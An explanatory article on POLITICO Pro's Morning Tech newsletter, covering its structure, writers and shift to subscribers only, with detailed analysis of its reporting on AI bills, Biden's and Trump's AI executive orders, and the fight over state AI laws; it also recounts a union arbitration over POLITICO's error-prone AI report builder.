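# POLITICO Pro's Morning Tech newsletter and how it tracks AI legislation

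## What is Morning Tech, and how did it become a subscriber newsletter?

Morning Tech, which its writers call MT, is a weekday email newsletter on US technology policy. POLITICO, a Washington news organisation that began publishing in 2007, produces it for subscribers to POLITICO Pro, its paid service for people who work on policy. The newsletter covers what Congress, federal agencies, courts, state legislatures and lobbyists are doing about artificial intelligence (AI), telecommunications, antitrust, privacy and children's online safety. It dates from 2010 or earlier, and anyone could get a version of it free until the end of March 2022.

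Subscribers receive Morning Tech at about 6 a.m. Washington time, according to the episode notes of a University of North Carolina podcast. The episode featured Alexandra Levine, who then wrote the newsletter and decided each day what to cover. Two issues from February 2024 are time-stamped 5:45 and 5:49 a.m.

POLITICO describes Pro as a "comprehensive policy intelligence platform". It combines news with government directories, transcripts, tools for tracking legislation and regulation, and a system for logging contacts with officials. Customers choose between two levels. Pro Plus includes the tools and reporting in 22 subject areas, and Pro Analysis adds a library of explanatory reports and graphics. POLITICO says Pro has more than 300 journalists. According to its page on Pro's features, subscribers pick the newsletters they want and set email alerts by topic. In Morning Tech's 2024 issues,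 the names of members of Congress link to Pro's directory, and bill titles link to its legislation database.

### The parts of an issue

Each issue opens under the heading "Driving the Day", with two or three sentences on what the writer takes to be the morning's main news. A greeting and the date follow, often with something personal. In *The race to regulate deepfakes, AI before November*, Culhane (2024) told readers on 7 February that she could hardly wait until Friday to walk to a bookshop for a new novel. The writer then gives addresses for tips and calendar entries.

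In the 2024 issues, a short list called "Today's Agenda" comes next. It gives the time and participating officials for the few events the writer considers most important. *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation* (Culhane, 2024) listed four events on 6 February, including two House hearings at 10 a.m.

The main story runs under "Tech of the Town" and is usually the longest item. On 7 February 2024 it covered state bills against deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) in election campaigns. On 20 November 2025, *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (Miller, 2025) filled the same slot with a story about an AI agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia. The writer puts the news first and then breaks the rest into short passages with labels such as "The backdrop" or "What else we know", so that hurried readers can skip some of them. Much of the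 coverage is about upcoming events. Culhane's main story of 6 February, available at six in the morning, previewed a congressional hearing at ten and quoted from the prepared testimony of a witness, the engineering dean Louay Chamra.

Shorter items follow, mostly sorted by place:

- "On the Hill" covers Congress. On 7 February 2024 it included the failure of Senator Josh Hawley's attempt to get a quick floor vote on a bill about online child sexual abuse.
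- "At the White House" held, the day before, a report on a press call about a broadband subsidy that was running out of money.
- "In the Courts" reported that day on a judge's refusal to dismiss a federal case against Kochava, a company that sells location data.
- "On K Street" takes its name from the Washington street associated with lobbying. In the two February issues it covered Amazon and BSA, a software industry group, both of which wanted Congress to pass AI legislation.

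The headings vary with the news. Culhane's issue of 7 February also had an antitrust heading, and Miller's had one for POLITICO's technology podcast.

The label "First in MT" marks a letter, report or bill that the newsletter received before its general release. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, supplied one such letter, about competition in the chip industry, on 7 February 2024. The label appeared twice in that issue and once in Miller's. Culhane did not use it on 6 February, though she had also received Chamra's remarks in advance. The practice lets an organisation reach a specialist audience early and gives the writer an item that competitors lack.

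"Quick Downloads" and "Transitions" appear near the end. Quick Downloads has one- or two-sentence items, many with links to POLITICO or other outlets, and Transitions lists job moves among companies, lobby groups, government and research institutes. The last substantial part is a calendar of the day's other hearings, panels and webinars, with eight entries on 7 February 2024 and seven on 20 November 2025. The issue ends with the names and email addresses of the team, which had twelve people in February 2024 and eight in November 2025. Miller's issue also carried paid messages from an advertiser.

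Older issues had much the same structure. *Biden's competition order ramps up tech antitrust tensions*, Din's free edition of 12 July 2021, opened with three one-line summaries called "Quick Fix". Then came "Tech of the Town", a section on broadband, job moves, a reading list headed "Silicon Valley Must-Reads" and the short links. Din invited readers to send in events, but the public copy has no calendar. POLITICO may have kept the calendar for paying readers, or the blog that reposted the email may have dropped it.

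### From a free email to a Pro product

By late 2010 POLITICO had hired two writers from The Hill, a rival Washington newspaper, to cover technology. The first was Kim Hart, who wrote The Hill's technology blog. VandeHei, POLITICO's executive editor, announced Hart's arrival in a staff memo. The second was Tony Romm. According to Adweek's *Politico Acquires Another Blogger From The Hill*, Romm gave two weeks' notice and The Hill asked him to leave the same day.

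The earliest firm date for Morning Tech is 15 November 2010, when POLITICO (2010) described Romm in a press release as "co-author of POLITICO's Morning Tech". POLITICO also announced that it would launch Pro the following February, initially covering technology, energy and health care. Hart would lead the technology team, and Romm would be one of its half a dozen or so reporters. Pro would start with more than 40 journalists, about as many as POLITICO had at its own launch. Tim Grieve, Pro's first editor-in-chief, complained in the release that competitors produced "dry recitations of hearings and meetings", and Morning Tech's chatty greetings fit the alternative he had in mind.

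POLITICO kept its main website free. Its offer to Pro subscribers included exclusive access to breaking news, mobile alerts, invitations to events and "early-bird editions" of the newsletters, according to *Politico announces launch date for 'Politico Pro'*, a report on the trade site Journalism.co.uk.

That arrangement was still in place a decade later. An editor's note in Din's issue of July 2021 described Morning Tech as a free version of Pro's technology newsletter, which subscribers received at 6 a.m. The free edition was due "by 10 a.m.," up to four hours later. This delay mattered because congressional hearings often start at ten. A lobbyist with the early edition could read a preview and call a client or a congressional office before the hearing, while someone on the free list might not see the preview until the hearing was starting.

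The free version ended in the spring of 2022. *South Carolina faces suit over data-scraping ban* (Bordelon, 2022), the issue of 30 March, announced that from 1 April only Pro subscribers would receive Morning Tech, in an "expanded" daily edition alongside Pro's research and tracking tools. On 4 April POLITICO would start a separate newsletter, Digital Future Daily, to frame "the big issues in tech" for a wide professional readership. POLITICO gave no reason in the announcement. The change divided the audience by need. People whose employers would pay got the daily detail of bills, filings and job moves, while everyone else got broader coverage.

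The text of this notice comes from a copy of the email on a third-party site, but later evidence is consistent with it. Culhane's two February 2024 issues come from the Pro subscriber site and end with the names of the customer's account managers. A January 2023 POLITICO memo also mentions special editions of Digital Future Daily from CES, the technology industry's annual trade show.

### The writers

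One writer signs each issue, and a line near the byline credits colleagues who helped. The names of the writers between Romm in 2010 and the end of 2018 are mostly missing from the public record. Cristiano Lima had the job until March 2019, when he moved to a reporting post on Capitol Hill and Levine replaced him. Levine had spent three years running the New York Today newsletter at The New York Times, according to a staff memo in *Politico hires Levine to write the Morning Tech newsletter* (Roush, 2019), an article on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. By July 2021 Benjamin Din was introducing himself as the host, and Levine was still on the team list.

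Brendan Bordelon joined from National Journal and started on 25 January 2022 (Ahmed, 2022, *Bordelon to join Politico to anchor "Morning Tech" newsletter*), so he was anchoring the newsletter when it became subscriber-only. A year later his editor, Steve Heuser, told staff in a memo published on Talking Biz News that Bordelon often fitted "two or three fully conceived and scoopy storylines" into one edition. Heuser was praising a colleague on his promotion, so the description may be somewhat exaggerated, but it does show that the newsletter aimed to offer original reporting as well as a digest of other people's.

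Mallory Culhane, a digital producer who had already contributed items, became Morning Tech's main writer in February 2023 (Roush, 2023, *Culhane becomes Politico's Morning Tech writer*). The podcast directory PlayPodcasts still credited her as the author in late March 2024, but it is unclear when she stopped. Gabby Miller was on the staff of another publication until 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *Gabby Miller*), so she probably joined POLITICO that year or the next.

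It is not entirely clear who anchored the newsletter in late 2025. On 24 October, Roush (2025) reported in *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter* that Katherine Long, an assistant editor, would begin anchoring it the following week. Yet Miller signed the 20 November issue, which names Long only in the team list. They may have shared the work, or the handover may have taken some weeks. By June 2026, POLITICO's *AI and Tech State of Play* (2026), the programme for a subscriber briefing, gave Miller a different title, Capitol Hill tech reporter.

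Lima, Bordelon and probably Miller each moved from writing the newsletter to a reporting beat, and some former writers kept contributing reporting to it. Bordelon was one of two reporters who obtained the draft White House order on state AI laws that Miller covered in November 2025. The newsletter has had at least six bylined writers since 2019, but the reporters behind it have changed more slowly. John Hendel, for example, was on the team lists of 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025.

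Long is the latest anchor named in public reports, and it is uncertain who writes Morning Tech in December 2026. Heuser has since left in a restructuring, which *Politico global tech editor Heuser among the departures* (Roush, 2026) reported in March. Later that month, POLITICO chose Jonathan Greenberger as its new editor-in-chief. According to Semafor's *Politico taps a new top editor* (2026), he had persuaded executives at Axel Springer, the German group that owns POLITICO, that POLITICO had to act as a global player or lose to Washington competitors and AI.

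In September, POLITICO launched Decoded, a worldwide technology-policy operation that draws on nearly 50 journalists in Washington, Sacramento, London, Brussels and elsewhere (Roush, 2026, *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative*). POLITICO is also starting Code & Counsel, a newsletter on technology law that had begun to appear in preview within Decoded by 1 December (Roush, 2026, *Politico is launching a tech legal newsletter*). Its editor, Nate Robson, was listed second on Morning Tech's team in both 2024 and 2025. Code & Counsel will cover court cases, investigations and enforcement, which Morning Tech also covers. It is unclear how POLITICO will divide this coverage between the two newsletters, or whether Morning Tech will keep its present form within Decoded.

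### Which issues are public, and who posted them

Few complete issues from the subscriber years are on the open web, and most of the examples above come from three that were posted by people with a stake in the contents. Senator John Hickenlooper's office posted both February 2024 issues. In one, Culhane reported on Hickenlooper's proposals for AI policy, and in the other, on a letter about AI and jobs that Hickenlooper and another senator had sent to the Labor Department. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, posted Miller's issue, which includes an item on a letter the group had signed.

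Partial copies follow the same pattern. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reposted a March 2022 story that quotes one of its analysts. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, reposted an item from POLITICO's *All eyes on Rosenworcel's first public commission meeting* about a former fellow's job move. The American Economic Liberties Project, the source of the chip letter, had earlier posted a passage on digital trade from POLITICO's *Shenzhen shutdown threatens tech supply chains* (2022).

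These copies are not a random sample, so they don't show how often Morning Tech covers a subject. AI is central to the main story in all three complete subscriber issues, but each became public through someone with an interest in an AI item. Copies on sites that repost emails and news in bulk focus less on AI. Din's issue of July 2021 has no AI item. Bordelon's of 30 March 2022 has one, on a bill about the government's own use of AI, and *FCC finally faces House lawmakers* (2022), from the same month, previews a hearing with the telecoms regulator. Those issues also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which Washington paid far more attention to AI, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the posters' choices and how much from a real change in the news.

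The copies are better evidence of the newsletter's format and delivery time, because a senator's press office chooses an issue for its paragraph about the senator, without regard to the headings, calendar or time stamp.

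## How does it follow AI bills in Congress and the states?

Morning Tech covers a few AI bills at a time, usually ones that are about to get a hearing or a vote, or that a lawmaker or lobby group has just begun to push. It reports who supports a bill, who opposes it and what might stop it. Subscribers can follow the link to Pro's legislation database for the bill's full text and current status.

In the issue of 7 February 2024, for example, Culhane wrote one sentence about a bill that Indiana's House had passed unanimously, which would require disclosures on AI-generated campaign advertisements. The sentence linked to the database entry for House Bill 1133, where readers who needed the bill's wording could find it.

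### Pro's bill database

POLITICO calls the database Legislative Compass. It has more than 25 years of federal bills and up to ten years of state bills, according to POLITICO's *Automated political trackers to stay ahead of the curve*. An entry can include the sponsors, the text, roll-call votes, committee reports, official cost estimates and the White House's formal statements on the bill. Users can compare two versions of a bill, set alerts for any action on it and share notes with colleagues. A related tool searches what members of Congress have said on the floor and in press releases.

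Users can also give each bill a priority and a "stance", so an organisation's list of tracked bills doubles as a record of its lobbying positions. In 2025 POLITICO used the slogan "Prove your Impact" to advertise a tool that turned such a list into a shareable report.

The database is too large to browse. When POLITICO announced AI-written bill summaries in *Leverage AI-generated Bill Summaries for Faster Information Gathering*, members of the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024) had already introduced more than 11,000 bills. The summaries covered bills of at least 500 words in Congress, all 50 states and the District of Columbia. They were Pro's first use of AI, according to the trade magazine InPublishing. It is unclear whether POLITICO still offers them. Such summaries describe what a bill would do but not whether it has the votes, which Morning Tech's writers try to report.

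### Election deepfakes in February 2024

In late January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to skip the state's primary. In the main story of 7 February, Culhane reported that state lawmakers had proposed 21 bills on AI in campaign communications in the nearly two weeks since the call. That brought the year's total to 39 bills in 27 states.

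More than half of the year's bills had therefore appeared after the robocall. Some would probably have appeared anyway, because most state legislatures open their sessions in January and members file many bills in the first weeks. The total also counts bills that would ban deepfakes together with bills that would only require a label, and most bills of any kind fail. Culhane reported further down that at least 15 legislatures, including those of Kansas, Maryland and Oklahoma, were holding hearings on such bills that month, which is better evidence that legislation was advancing. Some state sessions last only a few months, so lawmakers who wanted rules in place by November had to act quickly.

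The count links to a tracker kept by Public Citizen, an advocacy group, but the story's text doesn't name the group as the source. Culhane also quoted Ilana Beller, a Public Citizen organiser, who said it was important that states were taking up such legislation. Both the story's numbers and much of its commentary therefore came from a group that wanted states to act.

Culhane also quoted Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who thought many of the bills were too weak. West argued that disclosure tells people where a false story comes from but does nothing about the falsehood. He compared it to a bank warning customers that it might defraud them, which doesn't help with the fraud. He pointed to a law Minnesota had passed the previous spring as a stronger model, and Culhane mentioned similar bills alongside it.

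| Measure | Status on 7 February 2024 | Approach | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Law | Bans deepfakes made without the subject's consent and meant to hurt a candidate or influence the result | 90 days before an election |
| Arizona, SB 1359 | Bill | Similar to Minnesota's | 90 days |
| New York, S 8400A | Bill | Bans making and sharing deepfakes to influence an election | 60 days |
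| Indiana, HB 1133 | Passed by the state House | Requires disclosure on AI-generated campaign advertisements | Not given |

For the election of 5 November 2024, Minnesota's 90-day limit starts on 7 August and New York's proposed 60-day limit on 6 September, so a deepfake posted in mid-August would fall under Minnesota's rule but not New York's. Culhane introduced the New York measure as proposed legislation but then wrote that it "prohibits" deepfakes, so a hurried reader could have taken it for law. The linked database entry would have made its status clear.

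The main proposal in Congress was the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. Its supporters included Democratic senators Amy Klobuchar and Michael Bennet and Republican senators Josh Hawley and Susan Collins. Culhane described it as an outright ban on creating deepfakes of federal candidates and pointed out that it would not cover state elections. Beller thought deepfakes of state and local candidates were very likely, but she preferred a federal law so that the rules would be consistent.

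At least in its current version, the bill is narrower than an "outright ban." The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes a ban on distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, with intent to influence an election or raise money. The bill exempts parody and satire, according to Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch after recess* (July 2025).

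Indiana's and Arizona's bills became law later in 2024. New York instead put a disclosure requirement for deceptive political media, the type of rule West had criticised, into its state budget. The federal bill got out of committee in 2024 but never reached the Senate floor, Axios reported. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, and in June 2026 Steptoe still listed it as "Introduced".

Culhane had also mentioned a belief, without saying whose, that Congress would pass no major AI law in 2024, and it passed none. The one enacted law that Steptoe highlights is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes publishing non-consensual sexual images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a notice.

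### The GOOD AI Act and the CREATE AI Act

Few bills pass Congress on their own, so much of the useful news about a small bill is about which larger bill it might join. On 30 March 2022, Bordelon reported that House members wanted to "shoehorn" the GOOD AI Act into a large package on economic competitiveness. Democrat Brenda Lawrence and Republican Anthony Gonzalez were introducing the bill that day. It would have created an "AI Hygiene Working Group" at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It would also have required OMB to set and periodically update rules for how agencies train and use AI.

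Bordelon explained why the plan might work. The House and Senate had passed rival competitiveness bills, and a conference committee of members from both chambers was about to negotiate a single text. Only the Senate's version had language similar to the GOOD AI Act. An identical GOOD AI bill had been before the Senate since October 2021. The new House bill therefore showed the negotiators that some House members in both parties would accept the Senate's language. A spokesperson for the House oversight committee said only that the bill was "being discussed".

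A database would have listed the GOOD AI Act like any other new House bill, but Bordelon told subscribers which negotiation to watch and which committee to call. The plan failed, and the competitiveness package became the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022 without the GOOD AI Act, which never passed under its own name. Similar language on "artificial intelligence hygiene" became law that December in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill to which lawmakers often attach unrelated measures.

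The CREATE AI Act concerned the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, data and AI models. The government had just started the resource as a pilot. In the 6 February 2024 issue, Culhane previewed a House hearing on AI and science and reported that the pilot would need money from Congress to continue. A White House task force had estimated that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

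Culhane thought the bill's source of funding could be decisive. It would redirect money that Congress had already authorised in the NDAA for 2021, which might win over Republicans who opposed new spending. The hearing could also influence that year's spending bills, which Congress was still working out.

Culhane wrote that members had backed the bill "to fund the program". That is a little misleading, because Congress normally authorises a programme in one law and funds it in another. Axios more accurately said the bill would authorise the resource. Even if it had passed, supporters would still have needed a spending bill to fund the resource.

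The bill did not pass. By July 2025 only the House had reintroduced it, and Axios reported that it had stalled "despite once being seen as an easy lift". Trump's AI action plan supported the research resource, which Axios said might be the signal Republicans were waiting for. Nearly a year later, Steptoe still listed the bill as "Introduced", with one named sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte.

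### How systematic lists compare

Steptoe's tracker lists more than 100 bills, each with its number, sponsors, status and a short description. It includes many that a daily newsletter would have little reason to lead with, such as a study of liquid cooling for AI computers and grants to teach medical students about AI. The tracker is a much better starting point than Morning Tech for finding out whether any member of Congress has proposed a rule on a subject.

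The list is less useful for judging a bill's chances. Steptoe marks most entries "Introduced", whether an earlier version of the bill cleared a committee or no committee may ever take it up. The entry for the elections bill, for example, doesn't mention the 2024 committee vote. Steptoe also leaves out state bills and warns that it has selected the topics. The list is dated 16 June 2026 but includes a House vote on 29 June, so a careful user would check any status against Congress's website.

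Axios Pro, a competing subscription service, took almost the opposite approach in its July 2025 tracker, which had only seven entries, each with the issue, the status and a forecast. Axios said of the elections bill that "we're doubtful this one makes it to a floor vote", because the mood in Washington had moved from caution about AI to speeding it up. Another entry covered an effort led by Senator Ted Cruz to stop states from regulating AI, which he had tried to put in a budget bill. Because the effort was not itself a bill, a list organised by bill number could easily miss it.

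Morning Tech is closer to Axios's tracker than to Steptoe's. Its writers can report on a planned bill before anyone files it, as Bordelon did with the GOOD AI Act, and they explain objections that a tracker's status column leaves out. But a daily newsletter covers the day's news, so a reader who saw only the issue of 7 February 2024 would not learn that the Indiana bill became law. Later issues may have said so, but too few are public to tell how reliably the writers return to a bill. Subscribers can use an alert in Legislative Compass to keep following one.

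State coverage may also be shifting to other POLITICO products. In August 2026, POLITICO Pro's home page, *Learn, understand, and act on the forces shaping U.S. policy*, advertised a California newsroom that had tripled to more than 20 reporters. Bordelon is one of four writers of Decoded, a daily newsletter that Roush reported would start on 5 October. Roush also reported that Code & Counsel will follow state attorneys general as well as lawmakers, and that Pro subscribers will keep access to it after a free preview ends in 2027.

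### The AI report builder

POLITICO also tried to use software to combine its reporting with the bill data. In September 2024 it announced a partnership with a start-up called Capitol AI (Semafor, *Politico's wonky Pro service to roll out new AI tool*, 2024). The product was a report builder, part of what POLITICO called its Policy Intelligence Assistant (MediaPost's *Politico Unveils Policy Intelligence Tools For Professionals* covered the launch).

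A subscriber typed in a request, such as one for an analysis of all bills affecting a particular subject. The software searched more than a million POLITICO articles, analyses and legislative texts and wrote a report with a source link for each paragraph. POLITICO called these reports "stakeholder-ready", so a lobbyist could in principle send one straight to a client.

The journalists' union found serious errors in POLITICO's AI tool. In one test, a staff member asked what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers," were lobbying Congress about. Tani (2025), in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, reported that the tool invented a position for the weavers on a real House data-privacy proposal and described the plumbers as supporting a real bill on taxing tips. An early version also referred to the "potential" overturning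 of Roe v. Wade, although the Supreme Court had overturned that abortion ruling in 2022 and POLITICO itself had revealed the decision in advance. Limiting the software to POLITICO's archive did not stop it from answering questions based on false premises or presenting old articles as current.

POLITICO replied that the tool was a test version and that subscribers were "thrilled" with it. At an arbitration hearing, managers argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply because product staff and engineers had built the tool. But Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, said he would not publish the faulty output he was asked about because it did "not reflect reality". *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) relayed the testimony from Nieman Lab, which covers journalism.

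The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. POLITICO's contract with its journalists requires it to give 60 days' notice and bargain before it introduces AI tools that materially affect their jobs. The contract also requires human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. According to PEN Guild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the union's press release, the arbitrator found that POLITICO broke these terms with the report builder and with a feature that posted unedited live summaries of political events in 2024. He wrote that AI, as POLITICO had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

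Most public information about the ruling comes from the union, which won, and the trade publication Press Gazette also drew on the union's account. But Tani's examples and Schatz's own testimony support the finding that the reports contained bad errors. In 2026 POLITICO agreed to shut down the report builder and not to bring back the live summaries, according to PEN Guild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

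The ruling did not concern Morning Tech or the AI-written bill summaries in Legislative Compass. In November 2026, after the ruling, POLITICO began a test that lets some energy subscribers use its journalism inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. The test does not include technology coverage.

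## How does it cover executive orders, agencies and the fight over state AI laws?

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. In its public issues, Morning Tech describes leaked drafts of orders before the president signs them, or reports months later that members of Congress want to know whether an agency has done what an order required.

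The newsletter has also followed a long campaign for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. By early December 2026, the campaign's supporters had won an executive order against state AI laws, but Congress had not passed a preemption law.

### Biden's order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Miller (2023), then still at Tech Policy Press, explained in *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!* that the order required developers of models that might threaten national security to share their safety-test results. It also required the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. According to the law firm Mintz (2023), the order simplified visa applications for AI specialists and started a government hiring drive. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, welcomed it but said that "all executive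 orders are limited in what they can do" and that Congress had to follow with legislation.

No Morning Tech issue from the week the order was signed appears to be public. The website Political Wire (2023) preserved a short passage from POLITICO's main report, which gave the order's length as 111 pages. POLITICO's reporters wrote that both the tech industry and its critics supported the order, and that its size suggested an attempt to "paper over the growing tension between Washington's rival AI factions".

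The newsletter followed up on Biden's order in two February 2024 issues. On 7 February, Culhane reported that Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Mike Braun, a Republican, had written to Julie Su, the acting labour secretary. The order required the Labor Department to assess how well federal agencies could help workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and to develop best practices for employers. The senators asked how the work was going, how the guidelines would keep up with the technology and whether Congress needed to update any laws.

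The order had given the department 180 days for both tasks, so neither was due until late April. Culhane's item left out the deadline, so readers could not tell whether the department was late. The department published principles for employers in May 2024 and fuller best practices in October.

The 6 February issue covered another of the order's tasks, a two-year pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation had launched less than two weeks earlier. Culhane wrote about its funding and who would get access. Representative Mike Collins, a Republican subcommittee chair, planned to say at that day's hearing that the cost of computing had widened the gap between Big Tech and academic researchers. Louay Chamra, the engineering dean at Oakland University, would ask Congress and the agencies to let more institutions take part in government research. His university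 couldn't join some federal programmes because of its research classification.

Biden's order contained more than a hundred tasks. The newsletter covered these two because of a letter and a hearing. A task that no member of Congress had raised that week would have been easier to miss.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and undo whatever conflicted with his own policy, but the research pilot continued.

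### The FCC and cloned voices

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, could act on AI without a new executive order or law. Days after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel made a proposal against robocalls that use cloned voices. On 7 February 2024 Culhane reported that Democratic senators Ben Ray Luján and Mark Kelly had urged her to go ahead with it, in a letter they gave exclusively to Morning Tech.

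The FCC announced the next day that its commissioners had approved the proposal unanimously. The senators' letter is very unlikely to have decided the outcome, since the proposal was Rosenworcel's own and the announcement came just two days after they wrote.

The measure was a declaratory ruling, an agency's statement of what an existing law means, and it took effect immediately. Culhane had called it a "proposed rule", which would normally mean months of public comment. The commissioners decided that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law already barred most calls with artificial voices unless the recipient had consented, so the ruling was not a complete ban. In September 2024 the FCC fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire call $6 million, but for falsifying the caller's number, which was illegal regardless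 of the ruling.

Culhane did point out that the FCC's action would cover only some of the problem. It did nothing about fake videos or images online.

Another exclusive in the issue was harder to follow because it never named the agency involved. It reported that a coalition of competition groups had praised "the agency's investigation" into large companies' investments in AI start-ups. Regular readers would have known that the agency was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and antitrust, but anyone else had to open the link to find out.

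### From Amazon's "patchwork" to a 99–1 vote

The same issue of Morning Tech included an early sign of the fight over state AI laws. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, had published a post that morning asking Congress to act on AI and "avoid a patchwork of state regulations". He wrote that state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year and that the federal government should take the lead.

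Culhane explained the request by comparing it with an earlier fight over privacy. After California passed the first state privacy law in 2018, technology companies lobbied Congress for a lighter national law that would override it. Congress didn't pass one, and the companies learned to tolerate state laws and sometimes shape them. Culhane thought the companies were in "no hurry to repeat that process on AI" and might lobby harder for a federal law if states began passing AI laws.

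This forecast was right. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, and a year later House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz tied a version of the ban to federal broadband money, so states with AI rules would risk losing funds. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed the day before and even Cruz then voted for removal.

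### The leaked draft order of November 2025

That autumn, Republican leaders were "again shopping" language against state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). On 18 November, Trump called for adding such a provision to the NDAA, the yearly defence bill.

Two days later, Miller reported in Morning Tech that Trump might also act alone. Bordelon and Christine Mui had obtained draft documents for an executive order against state AI laws. The White House planned to issue the order "as soon as Friday", 21 November. The Information, Reuters and Semafor had also reported on the draft, according to Transformer, an AI newsletter that published the full text.

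Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) was more cautious, warning that the order was "in flux" and that an order would have much less force than legislation. Miller included only a White House official's comment that talk of an order was speculation until officially announced.

Trump did not sign the order that Friday. The White House had put the draft on hold, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *White House Pauses Draft Order Aimed at Challenging State AI Regulations* (2025). He signed a revised version on 11 December. Its title had changed from "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" to the milder *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). All five measures that Morning Tech had described survived in some form.

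| Body or funds | Miller's account of the draft, 20 November | Signed order, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | A task force challenges state AI regulations | The same, within 30 days, but only against laws inconsistent with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework |
| Commerce Department | Publishes a review of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days | The same deadline; the review may also list state laws that promote innovation |
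| Broadband funds | Restrictions for states with strict AI rules | States with "onerous" laws lose "non-deployment" funds, as far as federal law allows |
| FTC | Investigates whether state requirements violate the FTC Act | Issues a policy statement within 90 days on when the Act overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs |
| FCC | Considers a disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws | The same, starting within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list |

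The broadband money comes from a federal programme to extend internet access. "Non-deployment" funds are what a state has left after paying to build the networks, so the order didn't threaten the construction money.

The FTC entry differs because Miller's summary was imprecise. The leaked draft, like the signed order, called for a policy statement, not an investigation. An investigation could have led to a case against a particular state requirement, while a policy statement gives the agency's view of the law, which a court may reject.

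Miller also left out two parts of the draft. One told all agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with AI laws the administration opposed, which could involve far more money than the broadband programme. The other told White House officials to write a bill for Congress that would override state laws.

The White House's most important change to the draft order was to add exceptions to the proposed bill. Under the signed order, the bill must not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, or states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the bill, so the Justice Department can still sue over a child-safety law. In February 2026 the White House opposed Utah's HB 286, and the law firm Mintz (2026) cited this opposition as evidence that a child-safety purpose would not always protect a state measure.

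The signed order also dropped an attack on California's AI disclosure law and named only Colorado's.

### Did the forecast about the defence bill hold?

Morning Tech was sceptical about the other route, through the NDAA. A person close to House Republican leaders told POLITICO's Benjamin Guggenheim that it was hard to get agreement from "all four corners", meaning the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each chamber's Armed Services Committee. Leaders of the commerce committees would probably have to agree too, and Democrats didn't want to override state rules without federal ones in place. A second anonymous source said the White House was now involved, but that it was "hard to see this coming together".

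As forecast, Congress left preemption out of the final bill, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The order he had signed a week earlier is, by its own terms, a stopgap until a national standard exists.

Miller's item usefully identified the people whose agreement the plan needed, but one sentence was confusing. After writing that Democrats were wary, Miller continued, "That includes the chairs and ranking members of the Armed Services committees." The chairs were Republicans, so the sentence seems to describe the "four corners" mentioned one paragraph earlier.

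The issue also reported objections from more than 250 groups. Its short links included a request from two advocacy groups that House majority leader Steve Scalise release the proposed text, so most supporters and opponents had probably not read the language they were arguing about.

The draft order argued that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. Transformer pointed out that this closely resembled an argument the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. Miller did not mention the resemblance and referred to Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, only as a supporter of the NDAA plan.

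### The order's effects in 2026

No complete Morning Tech issue from 2026 appears to be public. The closest thing is *A rulebook for the AI in your glasses*, a story by Aaron Mak, a member of the newsletter's team. Mak reported that the NewDEAL Forum, a nonprofit group that includes state officials, had shared its AI advice for states exclusively with "POLITICO's Morning Tech team", in a rebuke to Trump's order.

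The story almost certainly dates from December 2025, just after the signing. NewDEAL's website dates it 28 October 2026, but Mak called Dorcey Applyrs, one of the report's leaders, the mayor-elect of Albany, New York, and she took office in January 2026.

The order's 90-day deadlines fell on 11 March 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported on 1 April that they had passed with states still waiting for clarity. The FCC's deadline runs from the publication of the Commerce Department's list, so any delay in the list also delays the FCC.

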